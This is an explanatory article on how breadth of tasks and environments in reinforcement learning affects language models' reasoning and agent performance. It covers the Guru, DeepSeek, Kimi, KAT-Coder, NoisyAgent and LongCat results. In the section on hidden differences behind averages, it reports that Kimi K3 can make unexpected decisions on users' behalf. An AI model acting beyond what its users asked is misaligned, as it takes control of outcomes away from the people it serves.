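General reinforcement learning raised the mean score by about 4 points across the twelve tests with scores at every stage in this mode, but four of the scores fell. Yang and colleagues conjecture that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model on the hardest specialised problems. They accepted this loss to make the model more versatile.

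However, the evidence that breadth caused the losses is thin. Most of the fall on AIME came during supervised fine-tuning. The half point lost in general reinforcement learning is within sampling noise, because a score near 82% over 30 problems with 64 attempts each has a standard error of up to 0.9 points. Only the programming score fell by more than a point in that last stage. Each stage also changed the data, the rewards and the total amount of training together. To isolate the effect of breadth, a developer would have to train a second copy of the model on reasoning questions alone, for the same number of steps, and compare the two.

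### A comparison across six domains

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment with Guru, a dataset they built of about 92,000 questions in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. In simulation questions, the model must predict a program's output, or the input it received, without running it. Every reward was 1 or 0. They used a small language model to grade the science answers, tests to check the code, and fixed rules to grade the rest.

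They drew 3,000 questions from each domain. They trained two pre-trained models, Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on each domain alone and on all 18,000 questions together, using reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning. They then tested each trained model on every domain.

Training in almost any domain improved performance in mathematics, code and science. Performance in logic, simulation and tables improved little unless the model trained on them directly. The pattern was similar at both model sizes. Training on all six domains together worked about as well in each domain as training on that domain alone, and sometimes better.

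That last result suggests that the domains interfered little with one another. It doesn't show that breadth is better than more data of one kind, because the mixed set was six times larger. The mixed model was trained on the same 3,000 logic puzzles as the logic specialist, plus 15,000 other questions. Separating the effect of breadth from that of volume would require training the mixed model on only 500 questions from each domain, or training the specialist on 18,000 from its own.

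The choice of checkpoints may also have favoured the mixture. Cheng and colleagues tested each run every ten steps on 13 tasks and kept the checkpoint with the best average. A logic specialist's best checkpoint across all domains may not be its best on logic, so the specialists could have been stronger in their own domains than the comparison shows.

The experiment comes closest to testing whether breadth protects every group in the training mixture, since it reports results for each domain separately. It provides less evidence about whether a broad mixture raises the mean on unfamiliar subjects. The mixed model had trained on all six domains, so none was new to it, and the models that were tested on new domains had each trained on only one. Training on five domains and testing on the sixth, with the total number of questions held fixed, would test this directly. Cheng and colleagues leave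 open whether interference would stay small with more domains, and suggest that a larger mixture might need more careful balancing.

### Why some subjects gain from training elsewhere

Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to pre-training data. Web pages, textbooks and code repositories contain a great deal of mathematics, programming and science, so a model pre-trained on them may already produce correct solutions in these subjects, but only occasionally. Reinforcement learning on science questions could then make it more likely to work carefully, check its steps and finish with a clear answer, which would also help in mathematics. If the pre-training data contained few examples of a type of puzzle and the model has no usable method for it, these habits won't be enough, and it needs training on that type of puzzle.

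Their pass@k results fit this account. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on the full Guru dataset did better than its pre-trained version when each had a few attempts, but the advantage disappeared at 64 attempts. At that size, as in *DeepSeekMath*, training mostly made existing solutions more frequent. On zebra puzzles, which involve working out who lives in which house from a list of clues, the trained 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models both solved problems that their pre-trained versions didn't solve even with many attempts. The trained 32-billion-parameter model also kept its lead on AIME at every number of attempts tested, so the effect of training depends on the size of the model as well as the subject. A higher temperature, which makes the model's choice of tokens more random, also raised pass@k at large k.

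*Qwen3 Technical Report* gives similar evidence for mathematics. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Its average score on AIME 2024 rose from 55.0% to 67.6%, but its pass@64 stayed at 90.0%. Distillation from a larger model raised the same starting model's average to 74.4% and its pass@64 to 93.3%, so the model could still learn things that reinforcement learning hadn't taught it.

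The explanation is still a hypothesis, because Cheng and colleagues didn't measure how much of each subject the models had seen. Difficulty may account for part of the pattern. In mathematics, easier tests gained more than AIME from training on other subjects, and in code, basic function-writing gained more than the competition problems in LiveCodeBench. The puzzles and simulations that gained least were also among the tests with the lowest starting scores. So even when a subject appears in pre-training, its hard problems may not benefit from training on other subjects.

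All the models in the experiment also came from one family, Qwen2.5. Cheng and colleagues cite work in which random or even wrong rewards made Qwen models better at mathematics, while the same techniques helped other families much less. A model with a different pre-training mixture might gain less in mathematics from training on science, or more in logic.

The difficulty of training questions in one subject can also affect performance in others. In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on either their full range of mathematics problems or a harder selection. The model trained on the harder problems scored higher on AIME (21.7% against 15.8%) but lower on HumanEval, a test of basic programming (73.1% against 82.3%), where its accuracy collapsed partway through the run. Results on other tests were mixed, with a score 3.0 points lower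 on one set of table questions and 3.5 points higher on another. A developer who tested only mathematics would have chosen the harder set without seeing the loss in programming. Keeping a range of difficulty within one subject can therefore help preserve performance in others.

### Broad and narrow models on seventeen tests

Cheng and colleagues also trained models on the whole Guru dataset and compared them with open models that other groups had trained on narrower data. Two of those, Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL, had concentrated on mathematics. All the models started from Qwen2.5. These are some of the scores at 32 billion parameters:

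| Test | Guru | Open-Reasoner-Zero | SimpleRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 34.9 | 47.5 | 27.2 |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 50.6 | 55.7 | 46.5 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 90.9 | 84.3 | 81.3 |
| Tables (HiTab) | 82.0 | 63.3 | 69.0 |
| Zebra puzzles | 45.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Abstract grids (ARC-AGI) | 7.6 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| Mean of all 17 tests | 54.2 | 47.5 | 46.3 |

Guru scores an average of 6.7 points higher than Open-Reasoner-Zero across the seventeen tests. Without zebra puzzles, the lead shrinks to 4.3 points. Guru's training set included zebra puzzles, although the test used newly generated ones. Open-Reasoner-Zero leads by 8.2 points on the two mathematics tests and trails by 8.7 on the other fifteen, so a user whose work is more than about 51% mathematics would do better on average with Open-Reasoner-Zero, the narrower model.

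It isn't clear that training on a broader range of tasks made Guru worse at mathematics. The groups used different questions and training recipes, and mathematics still made up about 59% of Guru's questions.

The broad mixture raised the lowest score among the 17 tests from 0.5, on zebra puzzles, to 7.6, on ARC-AGI, where the model has to infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. But Guru's training set included ARC-AGI problems, as well as simulation questions from the same source as a test on which the model scored only 12.6. Including these two groups in the mixture improved their scores somewhat but left them far below the average of 54.2. This is evidence against the claim that breadth keeps every trained group above a useful minimum, at least for this dataset and model.

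### Unfamiliar tests and prompts

Two of the 17 tests lay outside Guru's six domains: IFEval, which checks whether a response follows instructions such as a word limit, and LiveBench, a collection of varied questions. Cheng and colleagues conclude from the results that training on several domains builds robust general reasoning, but the scores on these two tests give this only modest support, and only for the larger model. At 7 billion parameters, Guru scored 35.8 on IFEval and 18.6 on LiveBench, below the 39.6 and 19.8 of General Reasoner, a model of the same size trained mainly on science and mathematics. At 32 billion parameters, Guru came first on both tests, leading SimpleRL by only 0.2 points on IFEval and the next model by 5.5 points on LiveBench.

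Training on more subjects also doesn't necessarily make a model robust to changes in the form of the prompt. R1 was trained on mathematics, code, science, logic and general requests, but Guo and colleagues found that it was sensitive to how a user phrased a request. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt, a common way to help a language model, consistently lowered its performance, so they advised users to describe the problem directly and specify the output format. All the training questions were in Chinese or English, and the model might reason and reply in English when someone asked in a third language.

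## Breadth of environments in agentic models

An agentic model works towards a goal over many turns by using tools, so it has to train in a system that responds to what it does. In 2025 and 2026, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other developers put much of their effort into building such systems, often using language models to build them. The totals they publish range from about 1,800 to 51 million, but the developers count different things.

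### What can differ between environments

Environment diversity is variety in the states an environment can be in, the tools that act on it, the rules by which actions change its state, and the verifier that scores the result. Two airline booking systems can differ in all four. They hold different flights, and one takes changes through a function call while the other uses a web page. Only one refuses changes on the day of departure. One verifier compares the final booking records with the correct ones, while the other uses a language model to judge whether the customer got what she wanted.

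Each kind of variety prepares a policy for a different shift. If only the flights differ between tasks, the policy practises one procedure on new data. If the tools differ, it has to read their descriptions instead of relying on memory. If the rules for how actions change the environment differ, it becomes more useful to check what an action actually did. If the verifiers differ, the policy gains less from learning the quirks of any one of them.

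Suppose three developers each claim to train in 1,000 environments. The first runs 1,000 copies of one sandbox, an isolated computer where an agent can run commands without affecting anything else. The copies let the trainer collect rollouts faster, but the expected-reward formula still has only one term, and a policy can't learn anything in one copy that it couldn't learn in another.

The second developer uses 1,000 code repositories. The states differ a great deal, since a web framework and a chemistry library contain different code and break in different ways. But the tools and the form of the reward stay the same, because every repository has the same command line and test harness. A policy could become good at all 1,000 without dealing with a customer or a spreadsheet.

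The third developer uses a program to generate 1,000 databases on subjects such as hotels, hospitals and warehouses, each with its own lookup functions. The states, tools and verifiers all differ, but if every task consists of fetching records and choosing a combination that meets some conditions, one search procedure solves them all.

One way to tell how distinct the environments are is to train one policy on ten of them and another on all 1,000, with the same number of rollouts, and test both on new tasks in the remaining 990. If the two score about the same, training on the extra 990 environments added little.

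A count of categories is also misleading when some are much larger than others. Ecologists account for this with an "effective number" of species, 1/(s₁² + … + sₙ²), where each s is one species' share of the population. If half of the 1,000 environments are about trip planning and the other half are spread evenly over 20 other subjects, the effective number of subjects is 1/(0.5² + 20 × 0.025²), or about 3.8, although the developer could truthfully report 21.

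### How DeepSeek generated its general-agent environments

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes step by step how to build environments of the third kind. DeepSeek used an agent to build them. The agent starts with a category of task, such as planning a trip, and a sandbox with a command line and a search tool. It finds or generates data on the subject, stores the data in a database, and then writes functions that serve as tools for the database. The report's trip-planning example has 14 tools for looking up information, such as the restaurants in a city or the weather on a date, and one for submitting the answer.

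Next, the agent proposes a simple task and writes two Python functions, one that solves the task and one that verifies a solution. The solution function may call the tools and do logical computations, but it may not read the database directly. A working solution therefore proves that a policy with the same tools could solve the task. If the solution fails verification, the agent revises either function until the solution passes. It then repeatedly makes the task harder, updating both functions each time and adding tools when the existing ones no longer suffice.

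The finished trip task asks for a three-day itinerary starting from Hangzhou, with no repeated city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. The second day's budget rules depend on the price of the hotel. If the hotel costs 800 yuan or more, the two restaurants must cost less than 350 yuan together and have ratings of at least 4.0, and the afternoon's ticket must cost less than 120 yuan. The rules are looser for cheaper hotels. Finding a combination that fits takes a long search, but a short program can verify a proposed one with a few comparisons.

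The agent's check shows that the verifier accepts at least one correct answer, but not that it rejects wrong ones. Since one agent wrote the task and both functions, the same misunderstanding can affect all three. A later section covers errors of this kind. The printed example also has very few rules for how its state changes. None of its tools books a room or uses up a ticket, so the policy can look things up in any order and never has to undo a mistake. Other environments in the set may be less static.

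This process produced thousands of combinations of environment, tools, task and verifier. DeepSeek then ran reinforcement learning on them and kept only the tasks that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. That left 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks, or about 2.4 tasks per environment.

The filter removes tasks that are impossible or have a broken verifier, but it also removes some that are just very hard. A task that the model solves with probability p survives with probability 1 − (1 − p)^100, which is 99% for a task it solves 5% of the time, 63% at 1%, and 10% at 0.1%. The training set therefore has few of the environments in which the model does worst, and a high worst-case score across the remaining 1,827 would provide no evidence about the discarded ones.

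Even some of the surviving tasks may contribute little at first. If the model solves a task 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight rollouts contain a success, and GRPO gets no signal from the rest. DeepSeek's version of GRPO also subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, which shifts weight away from tasks on which success is rare. Measured by the total size of the eight advantages, a group with one success counts 44% as much as a group with four, compared with 66% with the division.

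The tasks were hard for other models too. On a random sample of 50 tasks, GPT-5 did best, succeeding 62% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the earlier model that DeepSeek used for synthesis, succeeded 12% of the time and solved 26% of the tasks at least once in four attempts. If it had had a 12% chance on every task, the second figure would have been about 40%, so its successes were concentrated on the easier tasks.

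### The other 95% of the agent tasks

DeepSeek summarises the scale of its agent training as over 1,800 distinct environments and 85,000 prompts. A reader could easily take this to mean about 47 prompts per environment. The counts by type are quite different:

| Type of agent task | Number of tasks | Share | Environment | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 | 59% | Real | Synthetic |
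| Code repair | 24,667 | 29% | Real | Extracted from existing sources |
| Code interpreter | 5,908 | 7% | Real | Extracted from existing sources |
| General | 4,417 | 5% | Synthetic | Synthetic |

All 1,827 generated environments are in the last row. The 80,850 tasks in the other rows use real tools: a live web search service, software repositories, and Jupyter notebooks in which the model runs code to solve problems in mathematics, logic and data science.

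For the search tasks, one agent started from an obscure person, place or thing, explored it with search tools, and wrote a question and an answer. Several other agents then tried to answer the question, and a verification agent checked every answer with its own searches. DeepSeek kept a question only if the reference answer was right and all the other answers were wrong, so the set leans towards questions that its existing models failed. DeepSeek also added ordinary helpfulness prompts for which search is useful, and a reward model scored the responses against written criteria.

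For code repair, DeepSeek collected millions of pairs of bug reports and fixes from GitHub and filtered them with rules and language models. An agent then installed each project's dependencies and got its tests to run. An environment counted as built only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke none that had passed before. This process produced tens of thousands of working environments in languages including Python, Java, Go and PHP.

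DeepSeek calls these repositories environments, but the headline figure of 1,800 excludes them. Depending on the definition, the same training data contain four kinds of environment, 1,827 generated environments, or more than 20,000 if each repository set up for a repair counts separately. None of these counts is wrong, but comparing developers' totals means little unless they use the same definition.

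The counts don't give the mixture shares either, because DeepSeek doesn't state how often the trainer drew each type of task. If it drew agent tasks in proportion to their numbers, a policy that failed every general task in all 1,827 environments would lose at most 5.2 percentage points of its average success on agent tasks. A typical generated environment would account for about 0.003% of that average. The general tasks, which contain nearly all the variety in tools, would therefore affect the average least.

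### Synthetic tasks compared with code and search

DeepSeek tested whether training in the generated environments helps in environments that other people built. It started with the supervised fine-tuned V3.2 and applied reinforcement learning on the synthetic general tasks alone, with the model answering without visible reasoning. This setup excluded the effects of other data and long reasoning. DeepSeek then tested the model on τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers, and on MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, in which agents use software through a common protocol for connecting tools to models.

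Scores on all three benchmarks rose substantially above those of the fine-tuned model. DeepSeek compared them with the scores of V3.2-Exp, whose reinforcement learning in agent environments had covered only search and code. Training limited to those two areas had not improved performance on the benchmarks.

This is good evidence that skills learned in generated environments can transfer to environments from another source. It also shows that training on search and code tasks, even 75,000 of them, doesn't necessarily teach a model to use other tools, which is evidence against treating them as a substitute for the 4,417 general tasks.

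It is weaker evidence about diversity itself. V3.2-Exp is an earlier model with its own training history, and DeepSeek doesn't describe the two runs as matched in steps or number of tasks. The general tasks also look more like the benchmarks, since both involve calling unfamiliar functions to look up and combine records. The improvement could come from this resemblance, and perhaps 50 environments of the same type would have been enough. Testing that would require drawing the same number of tasks from different numbers of environments, for example 4,400 tasks from 20, 200 or 1,800 environments. A later section covers experiments that vary the number of environments.

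The finished model scored well on these benchmarks and on Tool-Decathlon, another test of tool use. DeepSeek also takes this as a sign that the model generalises, because the benchmarks' environments and tools did not occur in its reinforcement learning. V3.2 led the other open models in the comparison, scoring 38.0% on MCP-Mark against 24.4% for MiniMax M2 and 20.4% for Kimi K2 Thinking. But those models differ from V3.2 in size, pre-training and much else, so the reason for its lead is unclear.

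### Joint training and merged specialists

A developer with many environments can train one model in all of them at once or train several specialists and combine them. Moonshot AI took the first approach with K2, a trillion-parameter model. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a large pipeline for synthesising agent data, followed by a joint stage of reinforcement learning in real and synthetic environments. For the successor model, *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports joint reinforcement learning on images as well as text, along with a system called Agent Swarm that splits a complex task into parts and works on them in parallel.

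DeepSeek combined the two approaches in V3.2. It first trained specialist models in mathematics, programming, logic, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search, each with large-scale reinforcement learning. The specialists then generated training data for the final model. According to DeepSeek, models trained on this data performed only slightly worse than the specialists, and a further stage of reinforcement learning that mixed reasoning, agent and alignment tasks closed the gap. DeepSeek preferred a single mixed stage because models trained in successive stages often forget what they learned earlier.

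DeepSeek also trained a variant, V3.2-Speciale, on reasoning data alone. It beat the broad model on every reasoning test that DeepSeek reported for both, scoring 99.2% against 92.5% on HMMT, a mathematics competition, and 30.6% against 25.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. But DeepSeek had also relaxed the penalty on long answers, and Speciale wrote about 40% more on HMMT and 67% more on Humanity's Last Exam. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the narrower training data and how much from the longer answers.

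By the next generation, DeepSeek had dropped the mixed stage. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it trains a separate expert for each domain, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks or instruction following, and merges more than ten of them by on-policy distillation. In this method the student model writes its own rollouts and learns to match the probabilities that the relevant expert would have given to each token. The objective is to minimise

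L(θ) = w₁D(π‖E₁) + w₂D(π‖E₂) + … + w_N D(π‖E_N)

where π is the student with parameters θ, Eᵢ is an expert, wᵢ is the weight of that expert, and D is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the expert's. It is zero when the two agree completely. DeepSeek says that the weights typically reflect each expert's relative importance, but it gives no values. In its view, this method avoids much of the loss in performance that often comes with mixed reinforcement learning, which it had praised for balancing domains in V3.2.

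Merging removes the reward from the last stage of training and instead gives the student a separate target in each domain. This partly resembles minimising regret, with each expert standing in for the unknown best policy in its domain. But minimax regret depends on the largest gap, while L is a weighted mean of gaps, so the student can stay far from one expert if it comes close enough to the others. A worst-case version would replace the sum with a maximum.

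Even a small gap per token guarantees little for long tasks. By Pinsker's inequality, the success rates of student and expert differ by at most √(D/2), where D is the total gap over a whole rollout. If the gap averages 0.00001 per token, D is 0.02 for an answer of 2,000 tokens, and the success rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points. For an agent's rollout of 100,000 tokens, D is 1 and the limit rises to 71 points. The actual difference may be much smaller, but the objective doesn't ensure it.

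An agent expert is itself trained on a mixture of environments, usually to maximize average performance, so it can still be weak in some of them. A student that copies the expert perfectly also copies those weaknesses. Merging specialists can reduce conflicts between mathematics and customer service, but not between two kinds of customer service that share an expert.

### Environments built from people's work

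For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek drew more of its environments from actual use. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes how employees and outside partners used the latest model in their daily work and could choose to send back their interactions. DeepSeek built imitations of the software interfaces that appeared in these records, with the same input formats, outputs and restrictions. The imitations cover common office and business applications and more specialised company systems. Employees also reported the model's failures, and DeepSeek's pipeline rebuilt the tools, the user's behaviour and the conditions of each failure so that the model could practise on them.

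Generated environments like the trip planner are limited to what the generating agent can produce, while environments modelled on records of use contain what people asked for, at least among the employees and partners who sent their data. Replaying failures also shifts the mixture towards the model's weaknesses, but it includes only failures that somebody noticed and reported. A worst-case objective would make this shift by formula, and a later section covers methods that do it automatically.

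The coding environments come from complex or badly handled coding sessions and from popular GitHub repositories. Several agents build them together. One checks that the project runs in a container, chooses a starting point, designs a difficult task and lists what the tests must check. Another sets up the files and test code and removes anything that could give away the solution. Several more attempt the task, and an inspector reads their rollouts to look for errors, mismatches between the description and the tests, and ways to cheat. A repair agent fixes any problems the inspector finds, and the repaired task is then verified again. DeepSeek also trains the models that construct tasks, rewarding them for tasks that are difficult and correct.

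The final distillation used over 40 teachers. DeepSeek tracked the model's abilities during this stage and could change the mixture of datasets and the set of active teachers, so no single set of weights w applied to the whole run. Task speed can also shift the weights. V4.1-Flash's trainer starts an update once enough rollouts have finished, and short rollouts finish first, so they dominate the early batches. An environment with long tasks then has less influence at the start than its share of the prompts suggests. DeepSeek limits this effect by capping how many rollouts from each dataset run at once and by discarding some of the short rollouts that return early.

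DeepSeek credits better synthetic data and environments with "essentially all of the observed gains", because it made no changes to the standard training method. That supports the view that data mattered more than new algorithms. But DeepSeek also increased scale and made verification more reliable at the same time, so the gains can't be attributed to diversity alone. Comparing the finished V4.1-Flash with the older V4-Flash doesn't isolate the effect of diversity either, because V4.1-Flash also has a new architecture, more parameters and more pre-training data.

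### Counts of sandboxes

The largest published numbers measure computing capacity. DeepSeek says V4.1-Flash's training needed millions of sandboxes running at once. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) gives tens of thousands for a coding model from the Chinese video company Kuaishou. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, from the newsletter codepointer, puts the number at 51 million for agentic reinforcement learning of Moonshot's K3, released in July 2026. AgentENV, the system behind those sandboxes, runs agents in parallel on small virtual machines, according to Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI, kvcache-ai Open Source AgentENV To Scale Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

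None of these figures is a count of environments. If each rollout gets its own sandbox and each group of eight rollouts attempts one task, 51 million sandboxes are enough for about 6.4 million groups. Those groups could attempt 6.4 million tasks, with one group per task, or 64,000 tasks, with a hundred groups per task. Either set of tasks could come from a hundred environments or from tens of thousands.

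The model card for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has a more ambiguous phrase, "million-agent environments", which could mean a million environments or a million agents in far fewer environments. The card also has the phrase "robust real-world adaptability", which doesn't specify a range of conditions or a minimum score, so nobody could test it as a claim about the worst case.

| Model | Kinds of environment described | Published number | How the training is combined |
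|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Real search, code and notebooks; synthetic databases with tools | 1,827 synthetic environments; 85,267 agent tasks | Specialists supply data, then one mixed stage of reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Domains such as coding and agent tasks | More than ten teachers | Specialists merged by distillation |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Imitations of business software; code repositories | Millions of sandboxes at once; over 40 teachers | Reinforcement learning in several scaffolds, then distillation |
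| Kimi K2 | Real and synthetic | None in the report's summary | One joint stage of reinforcement learning |
| Kimi K3 | Long and difficult tasks | 51 million sandboxes | Not described in the launch post |
| KAT-Coder-V2 | Software engineering, web development, terminal use, web search, general tasks | Tens of thousands of sandboxes at once | Five specialists merged by distillation |

The objectives DeepSeek published for V3.2 and V4 are both averages with no worst-case term. The K3 launch post gives no mixture shares and leaves training details to a separate technical report. Developers may well track their weakest environments internally without publishing the results.

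### Differences hidden by the average

Some published scores are detailed enough to compare the average with the lowest result. V3.2's 80.3% on τ²-bench is the mean of its success rates for three businesses: 96.2% for the telecom company, 81.1% for the shop and 63.8% for the airline. An airline that chose the model for its average score would see more than one in three requests fail, if its customers resembled those in the test.

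*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports the model's results on the same tasks in eight scaffold configurations. This amounts to a worst-case test over a small, explicit uncertainty set. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, the scores range from 65.5% to 74.2%, with a mean of 69.0%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on the command line, they range from 84.1% to 90.6%, with a mean of 87.0%. DeepSeek's main results give the highest of the eight scores for each test. For DeepSWE, this is because the benchmark's official setup uses that scaffold.

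The best and worst scaffolds differ by at most nine points, which is fairly small, and DeepSeek considers this consistent with the variety of tools and formats in its training data. But the model was trained in several of the eight scaffolds, so not all of them test it under new conditions. DeepSeek names OpenCode, which has the lowest DeepSWE score, among its training scaffolds, but not mini-SWE, which has the highest. Without a second model trained in only one scaffold, there is no way to tell how much of the stability comes from varied training and how much from the model's general capability.

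DeepSeek also describes V4.1-Flash as able to complete over 95% of real-world tasks. Even if that is accurate for some mixture of requests, the remaining 5% could contain an entire type of work. One possibility, which DeepSeek mentions, is scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, its example, the model scored 31.2%, compared with 51.8% for Claude Opus 5.

Moonshot's newest model, K3, shows how the mix of training tasks can shape behaviour that benchmark averages don't reveal. In the launch post, Kimi (2026) warns that K3 can be too proactive, making unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it meets a minor problem or an unclear request. Kimi attributes this to training that emphasised long and challenging tasks. That would make sense if those tasks rewarded the model for continuing and seldom for stopping to ask, but the post includes no experiment to test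 this. Kimi advises developers who need firm limits to write them into the model's instructions.

Small differences in the interface can matter more than a change of scaffold. K3 scored 67.5% on DeepSWE in Moonshot's own scaffold and 67.3% in mini-SWE-agent, which suggests that it copes well with different tools. But K3 was always trained with its earlier reasoning in the context. According to Kimi, its output quality may become "highly unstable" if a scaffold fails to pass that reasoning back, or if a user switches to K3 in the middle of another model's session.

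DeepSeek-V3.2 has a milder form of this dependence. It keeps its reasoning while it works with tools and discards it when a new user message arrives. Some scaffolds, such as Terminus, send tool results as user messages, so the model loses its reasoning after every step. *DeepSeek-V3.2* recommends using the model without visible reasoning in these scaffolds. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the model scored 39.3% without visible reasoning in Terminus and 46.4% with reasoning in Claude Code, where it could keep its reasoning between steps.

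## Random changes to interfaces, tools and users during training

A developer can prepare a model for differences between scaffolds, like those that affect DeepSeek-V3.2, by creating them on purpose during training. A perturbation changes how a task looks, what the tools return or how the user behaves, but not the goal or the verifier. For example, if a customer wants one pair of black shoes in size 40, the shop's search can fail once, or she can talk about her holiday before she mentions the size, but the correct order stays the same.

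Roboticists call this approach domain randomisation. In 2017, Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector on simulated images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, hoping that a real photograph would look like another variation. In 2019, OpenAI used an automatic version to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. This version widened the range of each simulated property, such as friction, once the policy did well at the edge of the current range. Developers of language-model agents now similarly vary error messages, customers and tool formats during training.

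### How NoisyAgent adds noise

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, describe NoisyAgent, a method for training agents with imperfect users and tools. A second language model introduces the noise. For the shopping assistant, the types might look like this:

| Type of noise | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous user | She asks for "shoes for work" and leaves out the colour |
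| Inconsistent user | She asks for brown shoes, then goes back to black |
| Redundant user | She describes her holiday |
| Failed tool call | The search returns an error |
| Incomplete tool result | The list of shoes breaks off halfway |
| Misleading tool result | The price reads 80 yuan instead of 800 |
| Redundant tool result | Every shoe comes with its full delivery history |

NoisyAgent sets the user's behaviour before the rollout starts and adds noise to a random subset of the tool calls during it. Chen and colleagues keep the underlying goal unchanged so that the task remains solvable and the reward isn't misleading.

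NoisyAgent adds noise to at most half of the rollouts of each task and runs the others in the clean environment. It calculates advantages separately for the clean and noisy rollouts. Suppose that a task has four rollouts of each kind, and that three clean ones and one noisy one succeed. In a single group of eight, every success would have an advantage of +1 and every failure −1. The advantages would sum to +2 for the clean rollouts and −2 for the noisy ones, so training would on balance discourage whatever the model wrote under noise, including sensible reactions to an error message. With separate groups, both sums are zero. Each clean success has an advantage of 0.58 and the noisy success has 1.73, so the rarer success under noise counts three times as much.

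Training begins without noise. For each type of noise, the trainer tracks the gap between the success rates of clean and noisy rollouts on the same tasks. Once the gap falls below five percentage points, the trainer makes that type of noise more common and more severe. For example, it would do so for an agent that succeeds in 60% of clean rollouts and 57% of noisy ones.

A small gap between the clean and noisy success rates doesn't always mean that the agent copes with noise. On tasks that it solves only 3% of the time in the clean environment, the gap can't exceed three points, even if every noisy rollout fails. A trainer that measured the gap on such tasks alone would increase the noise anyway.

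### Success rates with and without noise

Chen and colleagues compared NoisyAgent with GSPO, the algorithm it builds on. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that limits policy changes over a whole rollout instead of token by token. The GSPO runs used clean environments only. The tests were two ordinary benchmarks, τ²-bench and VitaBench, and AgentNoiseBench, which adds user and tool noise to both. These are the average success rates over four attempts for Qwen3-32B:

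| Domain | Clean test, GSPO | Clean test, NoisyAgent | Noisy test, GSPO | Noisy test, NoisyAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 58.6 | 60.3 | 37.7 | 43.2 |
| Airline | 46.5 | 49.5 | 39.0 | 46.0 |
| Telecom | 43.9 | 45.4 | 39.3 | 43.4 |
| Food delivery | 27.3 | 29.0 | 23.8 | 28.8 |
| In-store services | 30.5 | 32.3 | 17.5 | 22.0 |
| Travel | 9.0 | 9.8 | 7.5 | 9.5 |

NoisyAgent gains 4.7 points on average in the noisy tests and 1.8 in the clean ones. The largest difference, seven points in the airline domain, is uncertain on its own because it comes from only 50 tasks with four attempts at each, which gives it a standard error of about five points. But NoisyAgent beats GSPO in every domain, with and without noise, and also does so with an 8-billion-parameter model, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

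NoisyAgent's protection against noise is uneven. Noise lowers its success rate by 5.6 points on average, compared with 8.5 for GSPO. In retail, where noise lowers success rates the most, NoisyAgent's drop is still 17.1 points, compared with 20.8 for GSPO.

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the method, using the smaller model and the food-delivery tasks:

| Training | Noisy test | Clean test |
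|---|---|---|
| Full NoisyAgent | 21.5 | 22.3 |
| Fixed level of noise | 20.0 | 21.5 |
| Noise in every rollout | 13.3 | 14.8 |
| No noise | 16.0 | 21.3 |
| No reinforcement learning | 11.8 | 13.8 |

Training with noise in every rollout gave worse results than training without noise, even on the noisy test. NoisyAgent, which raises the noise gradually, gains 5.5 points over noise-free training. It still gains 4 points when the noise level is fixed, and the 1.5-point difference is within sampling error. Mixing clean and noisy rollouts therefore seems to matter more than raising the noise gradually. No run calculated advantages across clean and noisy rollouts together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of calculating them separately.

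NoisyAgent also makes fewer tool calls on noisy retail tasks, 11.4 per task compared with 13.7 for GSPO, and writes about twice as much to the user. In one example, a customer returns a keyboard and a mouse while the tools produce intermittent errors. NoisyAgent files the return, but the untrained model finds both orders, then starts recommending desk lamps and never files it. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in 78% of the 23 tasks that NoisyAgent solved and the untrained model didn't. The GSPO model would be a better comparison, because ordinary reinforcement learning might also teach an agent to finish what it started.

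It is also unclear how new the test tasks were to the agent. Chen and colleagues describe generated training tasks in the main text, but an appendix lists tasks from τ²-bench and VitaBench. In either case, the agent trained on tasks from the same kinds of business that the tests cover.

### Noise in LongCat's many environments

Meituan, the delivery company where several of NoisyAgent's developers work, used the same approach for a model of 560 billion parameters. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in over 10,000 environments from more than 20 domains, with noise that increases as the gap between clean and noisy success narrows. Its results bear directly on whether a broad set of environments is enough:

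| Test | Before reinforcement learning | After training without noise | After training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 78.8 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| τ²-bench with noise | 58.8 | 62.2 | 67.1 |
| VitaBench | 10.0 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| VitaBench with noise | 6.3 | 13.3 | 20.5 |

Training without noise raised the clean τ²-bench score by 8.3 points and the noisy score by only 3.4. On VitaBench, the gains were 18.6 and 7.0 points. That run appears to have used the full set of environments. If so, training on thousands of environments without noise improved the model much less with unreliable tools and users than with reliable ones. Adding noise during training closed part of this gap without lowering the clean scores.

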